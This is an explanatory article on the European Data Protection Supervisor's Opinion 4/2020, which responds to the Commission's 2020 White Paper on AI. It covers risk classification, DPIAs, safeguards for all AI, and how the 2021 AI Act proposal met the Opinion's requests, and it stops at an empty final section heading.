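# The European Data Protection Supervisor's Opinion 4/2020 on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

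## The 2020 White Paper and the supervisor who answered it

Opinion 4/2020 is the European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) non-binding response to the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out options for an AI law from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, signed the opinion in Brussels on 29 June 2020. He considered the Commission's definition of "high-risk" AI too narrow, asked for basic safeguards on all AI whatever its risk, and supported a moratorium on the automated recognition of people in public spaces. The Commission did not propose its AI law until April 2021, so he had no legal text to comment on yet.

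### The office and its powers

The name EDPS refers to both an office and the person who holds it. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, together adopt most EU laws. They also appoint the Supervisor for a five-year term, renewable once, from a public list of at least three candidates drawn up by the Commission. These rules are in Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, which also governs how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The Supervisor may not take instructions from anyone, and only the Court of Justice can dismiss him.

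Parliament and the Council appointed Wiewiórowski on 5 December 2019, after he had served five years as assistant supervisor. His term ended in December 2024, but a Supervisor stays in post until he is replaced, and the EDPS website still listed him as Supervisor in early December 2026. Kelber (2026), formerly Germany's federal data protection commissioner, complained in October 2026 that Parliament and the Council had left Wiewiórowski a caretaker for two years because they could not agree on a second term or a successor.

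The office has two main jobs. One is to supervise the EU's institutions, bodies and agencies. There were more than 60 of these in 2018, including the police agency Europol, according to Privacy Conference 2018's *European Data Protection Supervisor*. The Supervisor can order an institution to change how it handles personal data, ban the processing, and fine an institution that disobeys. Fines for the more serious infringements can reach €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 a year. He does not have these powers over companies and national public bodies, which national data protection authorities supervise.

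The other job is to advise on law and policy, and the European Parliament and Council gave him no power to enforce that advice. They listed the power to issue opinions separately from the powers to order, ban and fine, and attached no duty to comply with the opinions. The Commission may therefore draft a law that departs from his advice, and Parliament and Council may adopt it. The EDPS (2014) accepted this in a policy paper on its advisory work, writing that EU lawmakers remain free to make political choices within the limits set by the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The courts are responsible for enforcing those limits.

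The EDPS gives advice in two legal forms, and the difference affects what the Opinion could achieve. Under Article 58 of Regulation 2018/1725, he may issue an opinion on any issue related to the protection of personal data, at an institution's request or on his own initiative. Article 42 is narrower. It requires the Commission to consult him after adopting a proposal for a law that affects people's rights in the processing of their personal data, and gives him up to eight weeks to reply in writing. If the proposal is of particular importance, the Commission may also consult the European Data Protection Board, whose members include the national authorities and the EDPS. The Board and the EDPS then coordinate to issue a joint opinion.

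The duty to consult is much weaker before a proposal exists. Parliament and Council wrote in the regulation's preamble only that the Commission "should endeavour to consult" the EDPS while preparing one. The Commission often did so anyway. In 2014 the EDPS already described informal consultation at the drafting stage as established practice.

A white paper is not a legislative proposal, so Article 42 did not apply, and the Commission did not have to ask for Opinion 4/2020 or wait for it. Wiewiórowski relied on his task of monitoring new technology and his general power to issue opinions. At the end of the Opinion, he noted that he would give his Article 42 advice later if the Commission proposed a law.

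### From the draft to the Opinion

However, the Commission had already consulted him on the draft White Paper on 29 January 2020, the same month that a draft leaked, and he had sent back informal comments. The Commission published the finished White Paper three weeks later, on 19 February, alongside a data strategy on which he wrote a separate opinion.

The European Commission opened a public consultation the same day. An online questionnaire covered three subjects: support for the development and use of AI, options for regulating it, and safety and liability. The Commission first set a deadline of 19 May. By April the date was 31 May, as Wahl (2020) reported in the legal journal *eucrim*, and the consultation closed on 14 June. It drew more than 1,215 contributions, though totals vary with what people count. The European Commission (2020) reported over 1,200 responses to the questionnaire,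 plus written input. AENEAS, an electronics industry association, reported over 1,250 replies in *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), including position papers sent in on their own.

Wiewiórowski signed the Opinion fifteen days after the consultation closed. He wrote that it elaborated on some of his informal comments from January and gave the Commission "more targeted input" in light of the consultation. He did not identify which points he had already made in private. This makes his influence harder to trace, because some of his views may have made it into the White Paper before he published them, and the Commission may have received others from several sources at once.

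### What the Commission planned

The Commission's White Paper aimed both to promote the uptake of AI and to address the risks of some of its uses. It did not cover military AI.

The European Commission put investment and adoption first in its White Paper. According to the figures it cited, investment in AI in 2016 was about €3.2 billion in Europe, €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. The Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year in public and private investment over the following decade. It also said it was "essential" that hospitals, public administrations, transport services and financial supervisors rapidly begin to use AI, and it planned a programme to help public bodies buy it.

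The Commission acknowledged that existing rules on data protection, discrimination, consumer protection and product safety already applied to AI, but it saw two kinds of problem. Some rules would be hard to enforce, since a person who suspects that an opaque system has discriminated against them may be unable to prove it. Other rules had gaps. General product safety law covered products but not services, it was unclear how far it applied to software sold on its own, and it dealt mainly with risks present at the time of sale, although an AI system can change afterwards through updates or further learning. The Commission also feared that member states would legislate separately and split the single market. Malta already had a voluntary certification scheme, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete ban. The Commission concluded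 that a new law specifically on AI "may be needed".

To avoid burdening small companies in particular, it proposed to put new mandatory duties only on high-risk AI. An application would normally have to meet two tests, and it would have to meet both:

- The sector test: the application is used in a sector where significant risks are to be expected. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the list would be open to periodic revision. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, border control, the courts and social security.
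- The use test: the application is used in such a way that significant risks are likely to arise. Signs of this would include legal or similarly significant effects on a person or company, a risk of injury, death or significant damage, and effects that people cannot reasonably avoid.

The Commission illustrated the use test with a hospital's appointment system. Healthcare may well belong on the list of sectors, but a flaw in appointment scheduling will not normally endanger anyone enough to justify legislation. The system meets the sector test but not the use test, so it would be exempt from the new duties. A harmful use of AI in a sector missing from the list would also be exempt, however serious its effects, and only existing law would apply to it.

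The Commission provided exceptions for such cases, under which some purposes would count as high-risk in every sector. It gave two examples. The first was the use of AI in recruitment and in situations that affect workers' rights. The second was remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database) and other intrusive surveillance technologies. The Commission added that it might consider further applications that affect consumers' rights.

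For AI that counted as high-risk, the Commission sketched six groups of duties:

- Training data would have to be broad enough to cover the situations a system will meet, and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination, for instance by sex or ethnic origin.
- Developers would keep records of how they chose their data and how they built and tested the system, and in some cases the data themselves, so that an authority could trace a bad decision back to its cause.
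- Those who deploy a system would receive clear information about its purpose, its limits and its expected accuracy. Separately, people would have to know when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
- Systems would have to be robust and accurate, produce reproducible results, cope with errors and withstand attempts to manipulate them.
- Humans would oversee the system, to a degree that depends on its use. Only a person might be allowed to reject a claim for social security, for example, whereas a machine might reject an application for a credit card so long as a person can review the result afterwards.
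- Remote biometric identification would have specific requirements of its own.

Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. That might be the developer during design and the deployer (the person or organisation using the system) once it is in operation. Companies from outside the EU would also have to comply if they offered AI products or services in the EU.

The Commission also wanted high-risk systems to undergo a prior conformity assessment before reaching the market, as many products in the EU already did. The assessment could involve testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithms and the data used in development. A system that failed because of its training data might have to be retrained in the EU, and one that kept learning in use might need repeated assessments. Member states could designate independent bodies to carry out the assessments,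 and national authorities would still monitor systems after they went on sale.

For all other AI, the Commission proposed a voluntary label. A company could choose to meet the high-risk requirements, or a similar set written for the label, and receive a quality mark to show its customers. The requirements would bind any company that used the label.

### The data protection law already in force

Wiewiórowski assessed this plan against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates risk differently. The GDPR covers the processing of personal data, which means almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to deleting it, with or without AI. The main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

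Some duties apply to all processing, however harmless it looks. A controller must have a lawful ground for it, treat people fairly and openly, and collect data for a stated purpose. It must take no more data than it needs, keep them accurate and secure, and delete them when the purpose is served. It must also be able to show that it does all this. According to the EDPS, the GDPR is based on the assumption that there is no such thing as "zero-risk" processing. When the risk to people is high, further duties apply.

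The most important of these for AI is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment that a controller must make before it starts processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Article 35 of the GDPR names three cases in particular:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
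- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data, or of data on criminal convictions
- large-scale systematic monitoring of places open to the public

National authorities can add to these. Poland's, for instance, requires a DPIA for using AI to assess creditworthiness. A Polish bank that wants to score loan applicants this way must describe the data it will use and why. It must also show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, which includes explaining why it chose AI if a less intrusive method would work as well. It then estimates the likelihood and severity of harm to applicants and sets out measures to reduce the risk. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, the bank must consult the data protection authority before it begins processing.

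A DPIA and the Commission's planned conformity assessment therefore cover different things. In a DPIA, a controller assesses its own use of personal data, considering its own customers or citizens. A conformity assessment would test an AI system against the requirements for high-risk AI before it went on the market, perhaps long before anyone knew all the organisations that would use it.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is rejecting a job applicant online with no human involved. There are exceptions, including decisions that the law authorises, and these come with safeguards such as the right to have a person intervene and to contest the outcome. Because of the word "solely", the article's wording does not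 cover a decision that a person takes with a machine's advice. Wiewiórowski acknowledged that the Commission's planned duty of human oversight went further.

The GDPR does not apply to police forces and prosecutors when they process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. They follow the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 instead. A shopping centre that ran facial recognition on its visitors would have to comply with the GDPR, but a police force using the same cameras to look for a suspect would be subject to the directive. The EU's own institutions follow Regulation 2018/1725, which has the same principles as the GDPR and its own versions of the DPIA and the right in Article 22.

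## What the Opinion asked for on risk and data protection

### Doubts about the need for a new law

Wiewiórowski doubted that the EU needed a new law to protect people whose data AI systems process. The GDPR already adapts a controller's duties to the risk, so extra rules for these people appeared "unnecessary" to him. The Commission had argued that existing law in many sectors does not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. Wiewiórowski replied that the GDPR covers all three wherever a company or public body processes personal data. He thought it also covered most of the duties planned for high-risk AI, such as robustness, accuracy and telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

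This argument applies only to AI that processes personal data, so it doesn't cover a factory worker injured by a robot that misjudged a distance. Wiewiórowski was also not quite consistent about human oversight. He wrote that the GDPR fully reflects it, but later noted that the Commission's version went further than Article 22. He acknowledged that enforcement was a problem too. Most national data protection authorities had reported that they lacked the staff, money and technical means they needed.

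The EDPS also complained that the Commission had not shown which gaps in the law its new rules would fill. It had listed risks without tying each one to a specific gap, and some of the risks were not unique to AI. For example, updates also change how ordinary software works, big data techniques can be just as complex, and some automated trains run without AI. He asked that the impact assessment for any proposal include a proper gap analysis, describing the relevant features of AI, the gaps in current law, and how each change would close them.

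The Opinion makes a long list of demands for an AI law, although Wiewiórowski doubted that one was necessary. He framed most of his demands on risk as suggestions for "when and if" the EU adopted such a law. The Commission seemed likely to propose one anyway, and many of his demands would bring it closer to the GDPR.

The Supervisor identified one gap in existing law. Predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime, can gradually make a neighbourhood heavily patrolled without singling out any resident. Data protection law mainly protects individuals, and discrimination law is hard to apply when there is no specific victim. He therefore wanted any AI law to protect groups and society as a whole, and wanted civil society organisations to help assess AI's effects on both.

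### Deciding what is high-risk

The EDPS found the White Paper's combined test of sector and use too narrow to protect people's fundamental rights, and pointed out that the Commission had acknowledged the problem by including exceptions.

For AI that processes personal data, the EDPS wanted to drop the sector as a condition for classifying an application as high-risk. Using AI in a sector such as healthcare would only create a presumption that the controller must assess the risk, and that any risk might be more serious in that sector. The controller would then carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to determine whether the application was high-risk, so an application in an unlisted sector could still qualify.

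He wanted the criteria for the level of risk to follow the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). The Working Party was the forerunner of the European Data Protection Board, which endorsed the guidelines in 2018. Wiewiórowski listed ten criteria:

- evaluating or scoring people
- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
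- systematic monitoring
- sensitive data
- large-scale processing
- matched or combined datasets
- data about vulnerable people
- innovative uses of technology
- transfers of data outside the EU
- processing that in itself prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

The final guidelines have only nine criteria because they leave out transfers outside the EU. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party included transfers in its April 2017 draft but removed them in the October revision. Wiewiórowski cited the revised version in a footnote, yet his list matches the draft, including some of the wording. The mistake has little effect on most cases, but a company that sends data to a server in the United States would meet one more criterion on his list than in the final guidelines.

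Wiewiórowski also used the criteria for more than their original purpose. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party wrote them to help controllers decide whether they need a DPIA. Processing that meets two criteria usually requires a DPIA, and meeting one is sometimes enough. A controller that still considers such processing low-risk must document its reasons. The Working Party said that processing is more likely to be high-risk the more criteria it meets, but neither it nor Wiewiórowski set a threshold for what a completed DPIA must find. He added that the assessment should consider the number and kind of people affected, the purpose, and the likelihood and severity of harm.

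His approach also relies heavily on controllers' own risk assessments. Access Now (2020), a digital rights organisation, told the Commission that the GDPR already had "a significant loophole", because controllers determine whether a system poses a high risk and needs a DPIA. Under Wiewiórowski's plan, a controller's own assessment would determine whether it had to meet the new duties for high-risk AI, which would give it a reason to find the risk low. He did recommend publishing at least the main findings of a DPIA whenever possible. He also wanted public test and audit procedures for AI that processes personal data, so that authorities could check it. BEUC (2020), the European consumer organisation, wanted more outside control, with authorities setting the method for assessing risk and operators of high-risk systems generally not assessing their own compliance.

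Wiewiórowski also wanted a wider range of harms to count, including general surveillance, concentrations of market power, and effects on democracy, due process, the rule of law and the environment. He thought the Commission had recognised many kinds of harm to individuals in its discussion of AI but considered far fewer in its test. The difference is smaller than he suggested, because the use test included significant "immaterial damage", a term broad enough to cover loss of privacy or dignity.

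A DPIA is not well suited to measuring some of these harms because it assesses risks to the rights and freedoms of individuals. Wiewiórowski had warned that data protection rules may not suit risks to groups. A company can estimate how its software might harm its customers, but it is much less clear how it would estimate the effect on democracy or market concentration. Wiewiórowski did not explain how a controller should do this.

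### Basic duties for all AI

Wiewiórowski's broadest objection was to the Commission's proposal to add duties only for high-risk AI. The EDPS called this an "all or nothing" approach and contrasted it with the GDPR's layered duties, which increase with the risk. Under the White Paper, an application just above the high-risk threshold would have all the relevant new duties, while one just below it would have none.

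The GDPR would still set the minimum requirements for AI that processes personal data. The contrast matters more for AI that does not process personal data, and for risks that the Commission considered specific to AI. The EDPS argued that the Commission had recognised a wide variety of these risks but proposed measures for only some of them.

He therefore wanted a set of "reasonable safeguards" for all AI applications:

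- technical and organisational measures, including documentation
- full transparency about the aims, use and design of the system
- robustness
- ways to hold those responsible to account, obtain redress and ensure independent oversight

He also wanted all AI systems to be accurate and free of unfair discrimination, which he considered too fundamental to require only of high-risk systems. He would have let companies rely on trade secrets to limit transparency only where strictly necessary. He did not say how much documentation or testing a simple system would need, so it is hard to tell how demanding these basic requirements would have been.

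BEUC had asked for much the same on 12 June 2020, more than two weeks before Wiewiórowski signed the Opinion. It wanted basic obligations such as transparency to apply to all AI, with stricter ones as the potential for harm grew. It also rejected the sector test and called for precaution and possible bans. Both BEUC and Wiewiórowski drew on the work of Germany's Data Ethics Commission.

Wiewiórowski based his case for wider safeguards on the precautionary principle, under which the EU may take protective measures before anyone has fully proved a serious risk. He said it applies when unknown risks are impossible to assess, or when risks are grave but no one can adequately predict how likely they are. Besides bans, the measures can include stricter standards, licensing, monitoring, labels or liability rules.

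The precautionary principle supports some of the EDPS's requests better than others. Under the Commission's 2000 definition, which he quoted in a footnote, the principle applies when a preliminary scientific evaluation shows reasonable grounds for concern. He gave no such evaluation for ordinary, apparently low-risk AI. His comparison with the GDPR is a better argument for imposing basic duties on such AI, because it does not depend on every application posing a grave or unknown risk.

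Precaution fits better with the EDPS's request to forbid some uses outright. He wanted the law to prohibit uses that are clearly incompatible with fundamental rights. He also wanted temporary bans considered where no one yet fully understands the effects on people and society. He borrowed a standard from the German Data Ethics Commission, which had proposed full or partial bans on systems with "an untenable potential for harm". Apart from biometrics, where he backed a moratorium, he did not list the uses he had in mind.

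### An assessment before every deployment

Wiewiórowski also suggested that the law require an impact assessment for "any envisaged deployment of AI systems". If the system processed personal data, the assessment would have to meet the GDPR's requirements for a DPIA. For other systems, the EDPS outlined four steps, citing an article by the legal scholar Heleen Janssen:

1. Identify the fundamental rights that the system affects or might affect, and check whether any of them is absolute.
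2. Identify the risks to those rights during development and deployment, their likelihood and the extent of their impact.
3. Find technical or organisational measures to reduce the risks and protect the core of each right.
4. Weigh the positive and negative effects of limiting the rights, and the benefits and harms to the individual.

For example, hospital software that allocates beds using only anonymous occupancy figures might not involve personal data, but could still affect access to care. The hospital would have to consider equal treatment, check whether the software systematically disadvantaged some wards, and look for ways to correct any disadvantage it found. It would then have to decide whether the gain in efficiency justified any remaining harm.

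This request goes further than the GDPR, which does not require a DPIA for every kind of processing. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party said, for example, that an online magazine sending a generic daily digest to its subscribers probably would not need one. Wiewiórowski expected most AI to need a DPIA anyway, and noted that authorities in Poland, Italy, Greece, Austria and the Czech Republic already required one for some or all uses of AI. Even so, requiring an assessment for every spam filter or stock-control program would set a heavier baseline of obligations than the one he praised in the GDPR. Access Now took the same position more explicitly, calling for human rights impact assessments for all applications and for developers and deployers to prove that their systems did not violate human rights.

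### Definition, institutions and vulnerable groups

Wiewiórowski thought the Commission had missed an opportunity to define AI. It had described AI as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power, which he considered ambiguous enough to include big data. He wanted a definition to consider at least four elements: a decision-making model, the algorithm that turns it into code, the input data and the environment in which people use it. These elements alone do not remove the ambiguity, since an ordinary tax calculator could be said to have all four.

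The EDPS also wanted EU institutions to follow the same AI rules as the member states. Otherwise an EU agency might escape duties that a national authority had to meet when using the same software.

The EDPS worried that a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the planned conformity assessment would cover some of the same requirements and reach different conclusions. A system might pass its conformity assessment while a DPIA found that the organisation using it could not comply with the GDPR. He asked the Commission to avoid giving authorities overlapping responsibilities and to ensure that they cooperate. A separate European AI agency, proposed in a draft European Parliament report, could make the overlap worse. He also expected little from the Commission's voluntary label, because developers had no standards for checking their systems consistently.

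The EDPS wanted the Commission to consider the risks to vulnerable groups in the development and use of all AI, and objected that it had explicitly done so only for facial recognition. The groups he named included children, older people, people with disabilities, ethnic minorities, women, LGBTQIA+ communities and workers. He suggested checks on data quality, human oversight, redress and a possible right to an explanation when AI harms someone. He also asked for an open-ended list of applications that might endanger equal treatment. He insisted that developers can and must also measure and correct bias once a system is running, in response to the Commission's statement that some harmful patterns could not have been anticipated at the design stage.

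The EDPS was equally critical of the Commission's enthusiasm for AI. The Commission had called rapid adoption by public services "essential", which he thought presumed that AI was the best tool before anyone had examined the task. It had also called AI in healthcare mature without citing evidence. He pointed to a review that found 531 studies on image processing but only 10 on disease management, which suggested that maturity varied widely within healthcare.

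### Credit scoring under the two approaches

Credit scoring shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants and rejects those with low scores.

Under the White Paper, whether an AI system for deciding on loans counted as high-risk would have depended first on its sector. The Commission did not name banking, but the sectors it named were only examples, and the law itself would have contained the full list. If lawmakers had added banking, the system would probably have been high-risk, since refusing someone a loan can have a legal or similarly significant effect. If they had left it out, the new duties would not have applied unless the system fell under an exception, perhaps the one that the Commission was considering for applications affecting consumer rights.

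BEUC assumed that financial services would fall outside the test. It warned that lenders were creating credit scores from data on where people live, what they buy and how they browse the internet, often with discriminatory results. But the Commission had used the rejection of a credit card application as an example when explaining human oversight of high-risk AI, which suggests it may have expected the law to cover at least some credit decisions.

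Under Wiewiórowski's approach, the missing sector would not matter. The bank's system meets at least three of his criteria because it scores people, makes automated decisions with significant effects and determines whether they can get a contract. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party had used almost the same example, a bank that checks customers against a credit reference database before deciding whether to offer a loan. Adding browsing data might meet a fourth criterion, combined datasets.

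The bank would therefore carry out a DPIA, as Polish banks using AI for this purpose already had to. It would have to consider, for instance, how likely the system was to reject creditworthy women and how badly a rejection would affect them. It would probably conclude that the system was high-risk and take on the full set of new duties. If it concluded otherwise, it would still have to provide the basic safeguards.

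It would also need evidence for any claim that the system was fair. The EDPS cited the Apple Card, which a software developer had accused of sexism in November 2019. According to the Opinion, the lender's system was too complex for the lender to demonstrate that it was fair. New York's financial regulator was still investigating when the EDPS wrote the Opinion.

### Objections about burden and legal certainty

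The European Banking Federation argued in its *EBF response to the European Commission AI White Paper Consultation* (2020) that no new AI law was necessary, because banks already followed the GDPR and detailed rules on risk management, investment advice and mortgages. If the Commission did propose a law, the federation wanted it to cover only applications that could cause serious harm, for example by endangering lives. The federation considered the possible exception for consumer rights too vague, and warned that broader rules could slow the adoption of AI and make Europe less competitive.

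But the European Banking Federation also saw a weakness in the sector test. A company outside the listed sectors might offer the same service as a bank without the same duties, so the federation wanted the Commission to use its exceptions to cover such cases. The industry was also divided on low-risk AI. In the German Banking Industry Committee's *Consultation on the European White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), associations representing about 1,700 banks asked for stricter requirements for high-risk AI and minimum standards for low-risk AI, which is close to Wiewiórowski's layered approach.

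Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann (2020), in a policy brief for the German think tank cep, defended the Commission's decision to limit mandatory duties to high-risk AI. They argued that extending these duties to low-risk AI could be disproportionate. European start-ups would have to pay for compliance early, while American ones could grow first and meet EU requirements when they entered the European market. Constant human oversight would also reduce the benefit of automating tedious work. They found even the Commission's definition of high risk too imprecise, and wanted only sufficiently significant legal effects to count.

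Wiewiórowski answered that the Commission had considered only the burden on companies. The EDPS wrote that sparing them might instead place a disproportionate burden on people's fundamental rights. He pointed out that lawmakers had debated a similar question over the GDPR, and thought that its layered duties struck a better balance. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that any duty on low-risk AI is excessive, since the basic duties could be much lighter than those for high-risk AI. But he didn't estimate what his safeguards would cost, and the assessment he wanted for every deployment would have added to the burden on companies.

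The Opinion's answer on legal certainty is weaker. With a fixed list of sectors, a developer would at least know early on whether the new duties could apply. If classification depended on each controller's data protection impact assessment, the developer of a credit-scoring system might not know before selling it whether it was high-risk, and two banks could classify the same software differently.

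## Which requests the 2021 AI Act proposal met

The Commission published its draft AI Act, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021, almost ten months after Wiewiórowski signed the Opinion. The draft met some of his requests but not the two broadest, which were basic safeguards for every AI system and an impact assessment before every deployment.

The table compares the Supervisor's main requests with the 2021 proposal. A match does not show that the Commission was acting on his request.

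| Request in the Opinion | Provision in the 2021 proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A clear definition of AI | Article 3(1) and Annex I: a single definition with a list of techniques | Partly met |
| The same rules for EU institutions | Articles 59(8), 63(6) and 72: the EDPS supervises them and can fine them | Met |
| No sector test for high-risk AI | Article 6 and Annex III: specific uses | Met |
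| A DPIA to decide what is high-risk | Articles 6 and 7: a fixed list, which the Commission can extend | Not met |
| Protection of groups and society | Article 7(2): the number of people affected counts when the Commission extends the list | Partly met |
| Attention to vulnerable groups in all AI | Articles 5(1)(b) and 7(2)(f): a narrow ban, and a criterion for extending the list | Partly met |
| Bans on uses incompatible with fundamental rights | Article 5: manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities | Partly met |
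| A moratorium on automated recognition in public spaces | Article 5(1)(d): a ban on live identification by police, with exceptions | Partly met |
| Basic safeguards for all AI | Article 52: transparency for a few kinds of system; Article 69: voluntary codes | Not met |
| An impact assessment before every deployment | No such duty | Not met |
| Publication of the main findings of DPIAs | No such duty; Article 60: a public database of high-risk systems | Not met |
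| Cooperation between authorities without overlap | Articles 56 to 59, 63 and 64: a European board, national authorities and shared access to documents | Partly met |
| An analysis of gaps in existing law | The Commission's impact assessment | Met |

### Listed uses instead of sectors

Under Article 6, an AI system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needed an outside conformity check under EU law. It was also high-risk if its use appeared in Annex III, where the Commission listed specific uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, border control and the courts.

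In a footnote to its *Impact Assessment* (2021), the staff document that compared options for the law, the Commission explained why it had dropped the sector test. It now considered broad sectors "not really helpful" for identifying high-risk uses. Document management in the courts may be low-risk even though justice is a high-risk sector, and a dangerous application may belong to a sector that looks safe. The Commission had already made the first point in the White Paper with its example of hospital appointments. Wiewiórowski and BEUC had raised the second as an objection.

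Point 5(b) of the proposal's Annex III would make credit scoring high-risk regardless of the lender's sector or its own assessment, except for systems that small-scale providers built for their own use.

The European Commission did not adopt Wiewiórowski's replacement for the sector test, a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) by each controller. It considered a similar scheme, in which the law would contain only general criteria and each provider (the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market) would assess its own product. The Commission accepted that this would be more flexible and could catch dangerous uses missing from its list, but rejected it because companies would face significant legal uncertainty and higher costs just to find out whether the rules applied to them. Wiewiórowski's version would also have created legal uncertainty, although controllers would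 at least have known how they planned to use the system.

Article 7 allowed the Commission to add uses to Annex III if they posed at least as great a risk as those already there. The Commission would have to consider, for example, how widely people used a system, what harm it had already caused, how many people it could affect, whether they could avoid it and whether the harm was reversible. These criteria mainly described the harm, whereas most of Wiewiórowski's ten criteria described how an organisation processes data, such as whether it combines datasets.

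To draw up the first list, the Commission started with 132 uses of AI from a draft international technical report and added others from Parliament and the public consultation. It admitted that robust and representative evidence of harm was scarce, partly because nobody was systematically monitoring AI. It therefore relied on court cases, reports by civil society groups and its own criteria.

The proposal also kept a weaker form of the White Paper's sector test, because the Commission could add high-risk uses only within the eight areas listed in Annex III. An online clothes shop's use of AI to charge poorer customers more, for instance, would probably fall outside all eight. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law to make such a system high-risk.

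### Bans and low-risk AI

Article 5 banned AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits their age or disability, if it is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also banned public authorities from certain kinds of social scoring, which means rating people's trustworthiness and treating them badly as a result. In principle, this met Wiewiórowski's request for outright bans, although he had not named these uses. The Commission did not propose the temporary bans he had also wanted.

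Civil society groups had asked for more bans, including on predictive policing and on AI that allocates social security benefits. The European Commission decided that transparency, accuracy, non-discrimination and human oversight would be enough to address the risks. It also thought such systems could help authorities use scarce resources better. Wiewiórowski had criticised predictive policing but had not explicitly asked for a ban.

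Outside the high-risk category, Article 52 required only transparency. Providers would have to design chatbots so that people knew they were talking to a machine, unless this was obvious. Those using AI to create deep fakes (realistic but artificial images, sound or video) would have to label them, with some exceptions. People would also have a right to know when a system was reading their emotions or categorizing them by their bodily features. For everything else, the Commission would only encourage voluntary codes of conduct under Article 69, so Wiewiórowski's "all or nothing" criticism still applied to most AI.

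The Commission compared five options:

- a voluntary label
- separate laws for particular sectors or uses
- binding requirements for high-risk AI (Option 3)
- the same requirements plus voluntary codes for other AI (Option 3+)
- the high-risk requirements for all AI (Option 4)

The European Commission chose Option 3+, arguing in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) that this option gave proportionate protection at the lowest cost. It expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Compliance for these would cost between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and verification could add another 2–5%. Option 4 would have imposed the same requirements on the other 85% to 95% of applications.

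This is a strong argument against Option 4, but that option was much more burdensome than Wiewiórowski's layered approach. None of the five options combined basic safeguards for all AI with stricter duties for high-risk systems, so the Commission's cost figures don't show that his approach would have been too expensive.

The European Commission reported that 42.5% of respondents to the White Paper consultation supported limiting the new requirements to high-risk AI, the option it chose, while 30.6% doubted this. Small and medium-sized companies backed the limit by 51% to 21%, and large companies and academic institutions also favoured it. More civil society organisations opposed it than supported it. Almost half of the opponents were individual citizens.

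The proposal also left out a general impact assessment. Article 9 required providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, and under Article 29(6) organisations using these systems would use the provider's information when they carried out a data protection impact assessment. But a hospital using anonymous occupancy figures to allocate beds would probably not have to assess anything, because it processed no personal data and Annex III did not list this use.

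### How far the Opinion explains the matches

The Commission cited the Opinion at least twice in its impact assessment. Footnote 35 lists it, alongside guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, as a source on how the GDPR applies to AI. Footnote 120 cites the EDPS again, after a statement that mass surveillance, profiling and scoring affect society as a whole and values such as democracy. That was one of Wiewiórowski's main concerns, so the Commission used part of his argument to describe the problem.

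Neither citation supports a choice about what the law should require. When the Commission explained how it had chosen the high-risk uses, it repeatedly referred to Parliament but did not cite the Opinion. In October 2020, Parliament had adopted a resolution on the ethics of AI that called for legislation. Its list of high-risk uses included recruitment, loans and the grading of students. The Commission described its list as largely consistent with Parliament's, and had also found evidence of its own. On credit, for example, it noted that in 2018 a Finnish tribunal had prohibited a lender from using certain statistical methods.

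Parliament wanted to keep a sector test, so its influence does not explain why the Commission dropped it. Parliament had proposed an exhaustive list of sectors, including banking, and a separate list of high-risk uses, and AI would have had to match both to count as high-risk. The Commission rejected this and sided with critics of the sector test such as the EDPS and BEUC. These critics may well have influenced the Commission, but its explanation does not distinguish between them. The Commission may also have reached the same conclusion independently, since it had needed exceptions to make the sector test work in the White Paper.

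Several others besides the EDPS advocated the bans. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI recommended a ban on mass-scale social scoring in June 2019, a year before the Opinion. More than 60 civil society organisations asked for one in an open letter, and Parliament also called for one. The Commission linked its ban on manipulation to recommendations by the Council of Europe and UNICEF.

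The Commission adapted its definition of AI from the OECD's and added a list of techniques. Wiewiórowski had wanted a definition to consider four elements, including the environment and input data. The Commission mentioned the environment but not input data. Its list of techniques included statistical methods, which left the boundary with ordinary software unclear.

The Opinion is more likely to have directly influenced the proposal's coverage of EU institutions. The EDPS put this request first in his list of recommendations, and it concerned bodies he already supervised. But the Commission also made him the AI supervisor of those bodies, which he had not requested in the Opinion, and giving that role to an existing watchdog was an obvious administrative choice.

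It is less clear that the Supervisor's opinion prompted the gap analysis, because the Commission's own guidelines already required one. The analysis does address his argument that the GDPR covered most of the planned duties. The Commission replied that data protection law places duties mainly on the organisation using a system and often leaves out the one that built it. The law also relies mostly on enforcement after the fact and on remedies for individuals. A harmful recruitment system could therefore reach many employers before any authority acted, and without proper records the authority might be unable to reconstruct the system's decisions.

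### The data protection authorities' verdict

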